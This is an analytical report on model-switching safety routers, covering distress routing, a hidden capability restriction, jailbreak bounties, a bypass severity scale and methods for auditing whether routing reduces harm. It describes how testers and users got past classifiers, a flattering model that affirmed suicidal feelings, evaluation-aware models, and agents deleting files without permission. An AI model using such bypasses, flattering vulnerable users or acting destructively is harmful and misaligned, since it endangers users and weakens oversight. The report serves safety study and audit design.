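|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Appropriate boundaries with the user | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The small differences in empathy and boundaries could be due to chance, but GPT-5-mini was clearly better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis and worse at keeping its advice safe. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

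Keeman and Keeman concluded that users had noticed a change in how the models handled risk and mistaken it for a loss of empathy. Their evidence for this is weak. They instructed every model to "be warm," which could have hidden differences in the models' default warmth. Most empathy scores were also close to the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. The scores came from an AI tool made by Michael Keeman's company, and no human raters checked them. GPT-5-mini also isn't the model that users identified behind the September switches.

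### Sudden coldness or continued warmth

One argument against switching models when a user is in distress is that a suddenly clinical tone could make them feel worse or stop them from talking. *PsychēChat* (2026), which describes an AI model for psychological counseling, warns that cold or purely analytical replies may increase the risk to people seeking help. The researchers based the model's design on this assumption but did not test it.

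There is better evidence that abrupt changes upset people who are attached to a chatbot. Keeman and Keeman cite a study of Replika, a companion app, whose users reported loss, betrayal and emotional harm after an update changed how their companions behaved. Many GPT-4o users described similar grief. However, these people had lost a companion for good or for an unknown time, while a safety switch in ChatGPT could last for a single reply. Their accounts also don't show that the change put them in danger.

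The opposing argument is that a warm model can deepen an unhealthy dependence. The Decoder links this worry to a spring 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering and led it to affirm destructive emotions, even suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. Some of the posts Lai collected also describe an intense reliance on GPT-4o. One user credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression and called it "my everything."

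That post could support either argument, because the same relationship may have both helped the person and made them dependent. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users as evidence that relationships with the chatbot could improve users' sense of wellbeing. In the scenario where a lonely retiree was becoming dependent, GPT-4o's score for recognizing a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. These scores are evidence that GPT-4o was worse at noticing the problem, but they don't show that its warmth caused the problem.

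Neither side's evidence compares people whose model was switched with similar people whose model wasn't. The case that GPT-4o missed signs of danger is stronger than the case that its warmth made people dependent. A service can respond to signs of danger without making its replies cold. GPT-5-mini recognized more crises than GPT-4o and scored just as well on empathy. In the invented example, the fallback model could have kept Juno's friendly tone and asked whether anyone would be with the woman at the hospital.

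Keeping the persona would be a mistake if the persona were part of the problem. If the woman had come to believe that Juno was alive and trapped inside the computer, a fallback model that went on playing Juno would support the delusion. The model could stop playing Juno and still be kind to her while making clear that it is a computer program.

### Telling people about a switch

In September 2025, ChatGPT named the active model when users asked, which helped only those who already suspected a switch. The answer could also mislead them, because their question might go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling reply. And if questions about the model's persona triggered the router, asking "Are you still Juno?" could cause a switch when none had happened before.

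The notices and labels in Claude's apps are more useful, because users who see them can treat the answer with more caution, try again or report a mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* asks users to report harmless requests that the classifiers block, which they can do only if they know a request was blocked.

A label has drawbacks too. Attackers can use it to learn which requests the classifier catches, and someone who has just mentioned suicide might read a notice about a flagged message as an accusation. Anthropic's notices are for technical subjects, so they provide little evidence about how people in distress would react. A service could avoid the word "flagged" and use gentler wording, such as "A different model is answering this message."

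The third option is to say nothing at the time, though the company may already have announced the practice in general. OpenAI published its plan for distress routing almost four weeks before users noticed the switches, and Anthropic described its hidden restriction on AI development in the safety report for Fable 5. But a general announcement doesn't help users work out which answers came from a different model or were deliberately made worse.

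### The safeguard that weakened answers in secret

Anthropic's hidden restriction applied to requests about building advanced language models, such as designing specialized AI chips or the systems used to train a model on thousands of chips. The original safety report, quoted by Willison (2026), listed three possible ways to weaken Fable 5's answers:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives.
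- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behavior by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic did not want to help other companies build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said it had hidden the restriction to release Fable 5 quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed a hidden one could cover a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives. But users can't report false positives they can't see, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether they were rare.

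Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI," and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible switch for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the hidden restriction "shockingly hostile," according to *Behold Mythos!*.

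Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same kind of research while hindering everyone else. Howard argued that AI would therefore keep advancing while power became more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who need to develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the restriction was narrow and wouldn't affect most AI research.

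Anthropic announced the change to a visible switch on June 10, 2026, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." It revised the safety report to match the next day. The change ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard also made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, which Anthropic described as "apparent distress." The company then checked the model's writing and internal activity for signs of distress and found no increase in the version it launched. In interviews, Mythos 5's answers included concerns about the hidden safeguard and favored the visible fallback, though they included some concerns about that as well.

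It is uncertain whether these signs reflect any real experience, and Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests that Anthropic not take its self-reports at face value. But the failures also matter for users, because interfering with a model while it works can make it fail in unintended ways, whereas a fallback model works normally, even if it is less capable.

### When an agent changes model during a task

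Developers may not see a switch as it happens, because an AI agent can work for hours without anyone watching. Suppose Fable 5 is rewriting a company's login system when a classifier flags the work, and Opus 4.8 takes over. Opus may name things and handle errors differently, or abandon a plan that Fable had half finished. The developer then has to review code written by two models that didn't coordinate properly.

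Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks, give some idea of the cost. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with switching | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points lower than Mythos 5. If that gap were the same on every task, using Opus for a fifth of the attempts would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3). Fable 5 actually scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. Mythos 5's lead over Opus may have been largest on the flagged tasks, or changing models partway through may have lowered the score further. The test has only 89 tasks, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

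Safety routing can have almost no effect on performance in ordinary programming. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

A switch also affects what the developer pays. If a classifier interrupts a reply, the developer pays the default model's rates for the input and the partial reply, and the fallback model's rates for its own answer. Anthropic credits part of the cost of processing the conversation again. If the block comes before any output, the developer pays nothing for a request flagged as a cybersecurity risk, but does pay for one flagged under biology, distillation or AI development. Anthropic charges for those three categories to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says they have the fewest false positives.

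When a flag pauses a conversation in Claude's apps, including Claude Code, users who have turned automatic switching off can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. If a classifier flags an agent's work at 1 a.m. and the developer returns at 8, the task will have been stopped for seven hours. With switching on, the developer might find the task finished, but would have to check up to seven hours of the weaker model's work.

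Pausing makes more sense when a company must know which model wrote its code, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. Switching is better for work that is easy to check, or when any answer is better than none. Some Claude interfaces always switch, according to Anthropic's safety report for Fable 5, so not everyone has this choice.

An off switch would be riskier in a router for people in distress. Those most attached to the default model would have the strongest reason to turn routing off, and some of them may be the people the router is meant to protect. A pause would be even worse because it would leave someone in a crisis without a reply. A service could instead let people choose the fallback model's tone in advance, which would give them some control and keep the protection in place.

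## Can users game the router?

People can avoid a switch, or try to cause one, by changing what they type. There is plenty of evidence of attacks, and Anthropic recommends rewording harmless requests that the classifier flagged. The evidence that people hide distress to keep the model they like is indirect, and the idea that a few people trigger a switch to get a better model is still conjecture.

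### Rewording a harmless request

Anthropic hasn't published how many users follow its advice to reword flagged requests, or how often it works.

Rewording may get an honest user an answer, but it doesn't fix the classifier, and the company may never hear about the mistake. A student who rewrites a blocked question three times may also look just like an attacker testing the classifier in the company's logs.

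### Hiding distress to keep a model

The closest evidence comes from people with AI companions. For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 of them, surveyed 43 and analyzed about 41,900 posts and comments from a Reddit community. They did this between October and December 2025, soon after OpenAI began routing emotional conversations. Many participants had changed how they spoke to their companion to avoid refusals and scripted safety replies. They didn't necessarily see this as breaking the rules. One who had found a way to talk more freely still refused to use jailbreaks, comparing them to hacking.

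Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people for *The fragility of AI companionship* and found that one way they coped with uncertainty about their companions, including uncertainty caused by the company's control over the chatbot, was to avoid certain topics. Neither study shows people concealing suicidal thoughts from a router.

People at risk do have reasons to hide their risk. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they were hospitalized.

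Participants also ranked six possible replies to a message about suicidal thoughts. Three offered crisis resources or a human contact, and three continued the conversation. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the first kind 1.30 places higher on average. The gap was 0.54 places among people who had had such thoughts, and only 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. But participants rated the importance of a chatbot being able to detect a crisis at 4.16 out of 5. They seem to have wanted the chatbot to notice a crisis but disagreed about how it should respond.

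Bad experiences may give users more reason to hide distress. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, one person was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and they went to sleep without ever calling. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt, scripted refusal can feel like rejection to someone in severe distress.

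Switching models is much milder than calling the emergency services, but someone who sees a safety notice may not know that nothing more will happen. If they then hide how they feel, the router is less likely to detect their distress and the default model is less likely to respond to it. One defense is to look for less obvious signs. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI updated its rules to make models pay closer attention to indirect signals of possible self-harm or suicide risk.

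People in distress can also use an attacker's tactics. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) warns that some users gradually persuade a model to break its rules, or learn over several sessions how to trick it.

### Setting off a switch to get a better model

In September 2025, a ChatGPT user could in theory have faked distress to get a reasoning model. There is no documented case of this, and there was little reason to try it, because GPT-5's ordinary router already responded to requests to think hard. After October, ChatGPT routed distressed conversations to its standard quick model, so faking distress would have gained even less.

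Triggering Anthropic's routes doesn't get users a better model, since the fallback model is weaker and people can choose an Opus model themselves. The incentive to game the router would be stronger if a company reserved its best model for people in crisis. Faked distress would then add false positives, which could lead the company to raise the threshold and miss more cases of real distress.

### How attackers have done so far

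Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic let outside testers attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one.

Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who could get past very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours. They found two bypasses, each of which worked only on one particular, fairly simple task.

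Real attackers might do better, because participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back and continue for up to 400 turns. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

### What a notice teaches, and what hiding it costs

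When a switch is visible, users can compare messages that caused one with messages that didn't and get a rough idea of where the router's threshold is. This helps a biology student predict which homework questions will go to a weaker model, but it also helps an attacker. Anthropic also names the risk category in the API, which gives both of them more information.

The safety margin makes finding the boundary less useful to an attacker, because the boundary separates clearly harmless requests from probably harmless ones. The dangerous requests lie further inside the blocked area.

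A hidden switch reveals less to attackers, but it also prevents honest users from rewording a request, reporting a mistake or trying another service. Attackers may still discover that something is wrong by checking whether the answer works. Hidden switches can also be hard to keep secret. When ChatGPT users noticed the unannounced router in September 2025, Lex was analyzing its behavior within a day.

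Once people know that a company weakens some answers in secret, they can suspect any poor answer. Anthropic already had this problem when it released Fable 5. Goldman reported that developers had complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes that made Claude Code worse. Dean Ball said the hidden restriction on AI development strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behavior. A company can name the model that answered but withhold the score and the passage that caused the switch, which limits what it reveals without deceiving anyone.

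### Why the number of tries matters

Suppose each attempt to get past a classifier has a 1% chance of success. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the service stops the account after five attempts, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%.

If a better classifier cut the chance of success to 0.5% per attempt, the attacker would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In this example, limiting the number of attempts helps far more than halving the classifier's misses.

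Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which can raise their chances with each try. But the 1% might instead mean that one attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do, in which case repeating the same method wouldn't improve anyone's chances.

A limit on each account also fails if accounts are easy to get. Twenty accounts with five attempts each provide 100 attempts, and the chance of success returns to 63%. Companies may therefore combine account limits with other measures that make it harder to submit attempts or open new accounts.

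### What these defenses cost honest users

Account limits are hardest on people who do a lot of legitimate work in a sensitive subject. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of a security researcher's requests, the researcher will reach five flags after about 250 requests on average, which is the third day at 100 requests a day. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and the researcher could lose access for a week as a result. A service could reduce this burden by giving more weight to serious flags.

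Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in biology and some other categories, makes large numbers of attempts expensive. Suppose a blocked request costs five cents. A hundred attempts would cost $5, which would deter almost nobody, but a million automated attempts would cost $50,000.

Legitimate customers also pay when the classifier wrongly flags their requests. If a biology company sends 10,000 requests a day and 2% are wrongly flagged, it would pay $10 a day for the blocked requests, plus the cost of the fallback model's answers. The charge doesn't deter hacking attempts that are blocked before any output, because Anthropic doesn't bill for those. But blocked requests in every category count toward the customer's rate limit, which slows down anyone making many attempts.

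Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts. They also require honest users to give a company personal information, though trusted access can give verified users fewer restrictions in return. Some people lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Verification may deter even people who attack models for a reward. Anthropic's smaller, private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, and the company said that verification requirements and the short duration had limited the number of attempts.

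None of these measures suits a router for people in distress. Charging someone for hiding suicidal thoughts, or suspending their account, would punish the person the router is supposed to help. It is better to give users less reason to hide by making the fallback model pleasant to talk to and explaining what will and won't happen after a switch. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly suggest asking people what makes human contact difficult and explaining what it would involve before connecting them to anyone.

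### How serious is a bypass?

Companies and governments also need to decide which bypasses require an urgent response. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a bypass on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same thing | The output greatly speeds up even experts' work |
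| Breadth | The method works on only one vulnerability | The method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the method into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The method is already public |

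The scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model find Log4Shell would have been serious at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it. The same bypass would get CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

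This scale is a sensible way to judge what a bypass has produced, but it could underestimate a method that researchers have tried only on easy tasks. Even if the method also worked on much harder tasks, it would score zero until someone tested it on them. US officials had a similar worry about the Amazon findings. The scale will work well only if reviewers test new methods on hard tasks before scoring them.

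People can also disagree about whether a bypass happened. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only public information, and that the separate classifiers were still working, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

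### Leaving for another service

Users can leave rather than try to fool the router, which is called displacement. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Le Chat, usually by copying over their saved memories and instructions. One had switched to a model on their own computer, where OpenAI's router has no effect. Some praised Grok for having fewer safety restrictions. Guardrails and model updates rarely ended the interviewees' relationships with their companions.

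These people were unusually committed to their companions, and they were reacting to model updates and safety rules in general, so the interviews don't show how many users left because of routing. Leaving can also be difficult. Wu points out that another model is a real alternative only if people can bring their established ways of using the old one. This may help explain why many GPT-4o users stayed and protested.

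When users evade a router, its logs can make it look successful. Suppose ChatGPT flags 1,000 conversations for distress one month and 700 the next. Some users may feel better, some may be hiding their distress and others may have gone to a chatbot with no safeguards. Any of these changes would reduce the number of flagged conversations.

An attacker who wanted only the vulnerabilities from the Amazon tests would lose nothing by switching to another service, since Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find them too. An attacker who needs something only Fable 5 can do would get less help elsewhere. Someone in distress would still be in distress after switching, and the new service may be worse at detecting it.

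## How can an audit show whether routing reduces harm?

To find out whether a router reduces harm, an auditor has to compare what happens to users when the router is on to what would have happened to the same users if it were off. Only one of these happens, so the auditor has to estimate the other.

The number of switches is weak evidence that routing reduces harm, because a router may switch thousands of people who were in no danger, or switch people in real danger to a model that responds no better. OpenAI's 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies came mainly from a better default model, so it doesn't isolate the router's effect either.

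### A formula for the net benefit

Suppose an auditor scores harm in points. A risky conversation leads to 10 points of harm on average if the default model answers throughout, and 4 points if the fallback model does. An immediate switch would avoid 6 points. If half the harm has already happened when the router acts, the switch avoids only 3. If the router also catches only 80% of risky conversations, it avoids an average of 2.4 points across all risky conversations.

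The auditor then has to subtract the cost of wrong switches and the cost of displacement. Here, displacement includes people who hide the danger to avoid a switch as well as people who leave for another service. The full formula is:

```
net benefit per conversation =
    p × (1 − m) × d × a × (D − F)    (harm avoided by correct switches)
  − p × m × e                        (extra harm from displacement)
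  − (1 − p) × w × c                  (cost of wrong switches)
```

The letters stand for:

- **p**: the share of conversations that are risky
- **m**: the share of risky conversations that the router displaces
- **d**: the share of the remaining risky conversations that the router detects
- **a**: the share of the harm that is still avoidable at the switch
- **D** and **F**: the average harm in a risky conversation with the default model and with the fallback model
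- **e**: the extra harm in a displaced conversation, compared with staying on the default model
- **w**: the share of harmless conversations that the router switches
- **c**: the cost of each wrong switch

The table applies the formula to two invented routers, each handling a million conversations:

| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Displaced | 10% | 20% |
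| Detected, out of the rest | 80% | 80% |
| Harm still avoidable at the switch | 50% | 20% |
| Harm with default and fallback model | 10 and 4 | 10 and 7 |
| Extra harm per displaced conversation | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless conversations switched | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of each wrong switch | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total switches** | **10,710** | **10,630** |
| Harm avoided | 2,160 | 384 |
| Harm from displacement | 300 | 600 |
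| Cost of wrong switches | 500 | 500 |
| **Net benefit** | **1,360** | **−716** |

Router A avoids 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2,160 points of harm, and Router B avoids 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 384. The two routers have equally accurate classifiers and make almost the same number of switches, but Router B causes more harm than it avoids. It switches late, its fallback model is only slightly better than the default model, and it drives more people away. Even if it drove nobody away, it would avoid only 480 points of harm, slightly less than the harm its wrong switches cause.

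The least certain number may be the harm done by a wrong switch, because estimating it means comparing a novelist's annoyance with the danger to a person at risk. An auditor can avoid choosing a value by calculating the break-even point. Router A reduces total harm as long as each wrong switch does less than about 0.19 points of harm, or roughly a fiftieth of the harm in an average risky conversation on the default model. Readers can then decide whether a wrong switch is that bad.

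The formula also works for dangerous technical requests, with two differences. First, displacement may reduce harm, making **e** negative, because an attacker who leaves for a weaker model gets less help. Second, most of the expected harm may come from a single very rare success. If one conversation in a billion helped someone start an epidemic, even a very large sample would probably miss it, so auditors have to rely on tests of what an attacker could achieve.

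For mental health, researchers don't yet know the values of **D** and **F**. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review identified 22 types of harm but concluded that it was still unclear how often chatbots' false statements, bias and flattery occur or how they affect users. For now, auditors can measure bad replies much better than harm to people.

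### Anthropic's tests of the whole system

Most safety tests examine a model by itself, but Anthropic has also tested some of its models with the classifiers and switching turned on. In these tests, one AI model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behavior, and another scores the conversation. Each investigation can include dozens of conversations, because the model playing the user can go back and try something else.

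Anthropic ran about 440 misuse investigations for Fable 5, and about the same number for Opus 4.8 and the older Sonnet 4.6. All three models had their usual classifiers. Fable 5 passed requests to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversations, and overall it was less susceptible to misuse than either other model.

This is a good result for Fable 5 as a product, but the test didn't include Fable 5 without the router. Fable 5 might have done better because of the switching, because its classifiers were stricter, or because the model itself was less willing to help. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8. That suggests the safeguards made the difference, but the two tests used different sets of scenarios.

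The test for Fable 5.1 came closer to the right comparison. Anthropic ran about 720 investigations on each of two models with the same weights, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers and its usual fallback models. Mythos 5.1 had no cybersecurity classifiers, and its other classifiers could stop a conversation but not pass it to another model.

Switching made Fable 5.1's scores slightly worse on several measures, as it had with Opus 5, because some requests went to a model that behaved less well but was also less able to help with anything harmful. That model was probably Opus 4.8, which took over cybersecurity requests. Biology and AI-development requests went to Opus 5, which had done slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's main behavior test.

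A model that scores lower on behavior doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Suppose the default model agrees to 4% of harmful requests and gives 10 points of help each time, while the fallback model agrees to 6% but gives only 2 points. Over 100 harmful requests, the default model gives 40 points of help and the fallback model gives 12. Anthropic's scores mostly measure how often a model agrees. To estimate **D** and **F**, an auditor would also have to measure how useful the help was, for example by checking whether an exploit worked.

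The missing test would compare three versions of the same model: one with no cybersecurity or biology classifiers, one that refuses requests the classifiers flag, and one that switches those requests to a fallback model. Comparing the last two would show how much the fallback model adds to the risk and how much it helps honest users.

Auditors can already estimate how much wrong switches lower performance by comparing Anthropic's paired models. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That gap is close to a direct measurement of the loss the safeguards cause on that kind of work.

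### What these tests can't show

Anthropic wrote many of the scenarios to be extreme, so a score depends partly on which scenarios the company chose. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. An auditor can't multiply the rate of bad behavior in such a test by the number of real conversations to estimate how often it happens in real use.

The models may also behave differently when they treat a conversation as a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found internal signs of this affecting the model's choices in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how the models' behavior changed. If the default model behaves better when it treats a conversation as a test, and the fallback model is less likely to treat it as one, the audit will underestimate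 how much switching helps in real use.

It also matters that Anthropic was testing itself. It chose the scenarios, built the classifiers, supplied the scoring model and decided what to publish. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 judged bad behavior more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another Claude model was responsible. That difference is too small to matter much, especially when comparing two Claude models. The choice of scenarios is a bigger concern; for example, Anthropic acknowledges that its tests for Fable 5.1 gave too little weight to bad behavior in other languages.

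Outsiders have done some of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs compared Mythos 5 with other companies' models on 173 scenarios, using models from three companies to do the scoring. But they tested Mythos 5 without Fable 5's switching, so their results are not evidence about the router.

### Transluce's study of people in crisis

The nonprofit Transluce published the largest independent study of how chatbots respond to people in crisis on August 31, 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviors, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

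OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic. According to Fried and Mills, the companies scanned a week of their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymous patterns, not the conversations themselves.

Recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69–82%. The main remaining problem was that models treated dangerous requests, such as requests for help writing a farewell note, as practical tasks.

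These results help estimate **D** and **F**. Switching someone from GPT-4o to a recent model could greatly reduce the risk that the chatbot reinforces a delusion. If the default model is already one of the better recent ones, a switch can reduce that risk by much less.

Auditors should score replies for both helpful and harmful behavior, because Fried and Mills report that the two increasingly appear in the same reply. For instance, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note they asked for. An auditor who only checked whether the fallback model mentioned a crisis line would count that reply as a success.

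Transluce compared chatbot apps with the same companies' APIs, which is the closest it came to testing a router. The apps include whatever routing and other safeguards a company has added for the public. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. This is evidence that hidden safeguards in the apps were not doing much good at the time of the tests.

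However, Transluce's comparison can't show whether a router was running, how often it switched or whether a switch helped. An app's own instructions to the model can also greatly affect its responses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and said that new instructions in the Claude app largely fixed this. Bad instructions could therefore cancel out the benefit of a good router in the comparison.

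Transluce also couldn't test older models such as GPT-4o in the apps, because the companies had removed them. So nobody can now repeat the study on ChatGPT as it was in September 2025. An auditor can check a router later only if the company keeps a working copy of the whole system, including the models it has retired from the app.

The conversations were also fairly short, averaging about 20 messages. Transluce's approach can measure replies very well, but the simulated users couldn't be hurt, find another chatbot or decide never to mention suicide again, so it can't measure displacement or what happens to people afterwards.

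Another simulation method, SIM-VAIL, can help an auditor judge whether a router switches models soon enough, because it scores risk turn by turn. If the risk rises sharply at the fourth turn and the router doesn't act until the ninth, the auditor can see how risky the conversation was during the delay. Researchers used SIM-VAIL to test nine chatbots in 810 conversations. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the 30 simulated users combined different psychological vulnerabilities with different aims.

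### Testing a router on real conversations

Several other methods use real conversations or real users. Each can estimate different parts of the formula:

| Method | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Replaying conversations through both models | **a** × (**D** − **F**), and part of **c** |
| Running the classifier silently | **p**, **d** and **w** |
| Random assignment near the threshold | The net effect in borderline cases |
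| Staged rollout | The net effect on everyone, including displacement |
| Following up with users | What **D**, **F** and **c** mean for people's lives |

In a replay, the auditor takes conversations that the router switched, cuts each one off just before the switch, and has both models write the next reply. Graders score the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. If the default model gives a harmful reply in 120 of 1,000 conversations and the fallback model in 50, the switch prevents 70 harmful replies per 1,000 switched conversations. Both models start at the point where the router acted, so the result accounts for the router's delay in switching.

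Anthropic used this method to study destructive behavior in Claude Code. It cut off real sessions just before a model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had several models continue for up to eight actions. In earlier experiments, a model was more likely to act destructively when continuing its own sessions, which were in the test because it had already misbehaved in them. Anthropic therefore used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

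A router audit can go wrong in the same way. Many classifiers read the reply as well as the question, so they may flag a conversation because the default model happened to write an unusually bad reply. Comparing that reply with a new one from the fallback model would make the fallback model look better than it is. The auditor should run the default model again, preferably several times, and include all switched conversations rather than only the worst ones.

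Replays are also hard to continue past the first new reply. Suppose the default model originally suggested calling a sister, and the person answered, "OK, I'll try her tomorrow." If the fallback model suggests a walk in the replay, that answer no longer makes sense. The auditor has to stop after one reply or have an AI model play the person, which brings back the problems of simulation.

### Running the classifier without switching anyone

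Before a company turns on a router, it can run the classifier on real conversations and record what the router would have done, without switching anyone's model. Human reviewers or a stronger classifier then check a sample to see which decisions would have been right.

Reviewers can easily estimate the number of wrong switches by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to estimate. Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and 450 of these turn out to be risky. Reviewers then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find no risky ones. A true rate of about 0.3% could still produce that result, and would mean nearly 3,000 missed cases. The classifier could therefore be catching almost all risky conversations or as few as 13% of them.

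Reviewers can narrow this range by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling. They should still read some conversations with very low scores, because a classifier that fails to recognize someone's slang may score a sensitive conversation far below the threshold.

A silent run shows which conversations the router would switch and when, but not whether the fallback model helps or how people react to a switch. It is best combined with a replay, which shows how the switch would change the next reply.

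### Assigning borderline cases at random

Only an experiment with real users can measure all the effects at once. Such experiments usually assign people at random so that the groups are comparable. A less drastic version randomizes only near the threshold. If the router normally switches at a score of 0.70, the experiment could have it switch every time above 0.75, never below 0.65, and at random in between. People in obvious danger would still get the fallback model.

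The company should assign each person to one group for the whole trial, because someone whose model changed back and forth would belong to neither. It should also keep counting people who leave or stop mentioning their problems. If the auditor dropped them from the results, a router that drove away its unhappiest users would seem to have made users happier.

Even without random assignment, an auditor can compare people who scored just above the router's threshold with people who scored just below it. If the threshold is 0.70, someone at 0.69 is probably in a similar situation to someone at 0.71, but only the person at 0.71 gets the fallback model. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs no change to the router. It fails if people can control their scores, as an attacker might by rewording a request until it just gets through.

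Both methods measure the effect of switching models in borderline cases, where the user may benefit less than someone in obvious danger would. If an audit finds no benefit near the threshold, that might be a reason to raise the threshold, but not to turn the router off.

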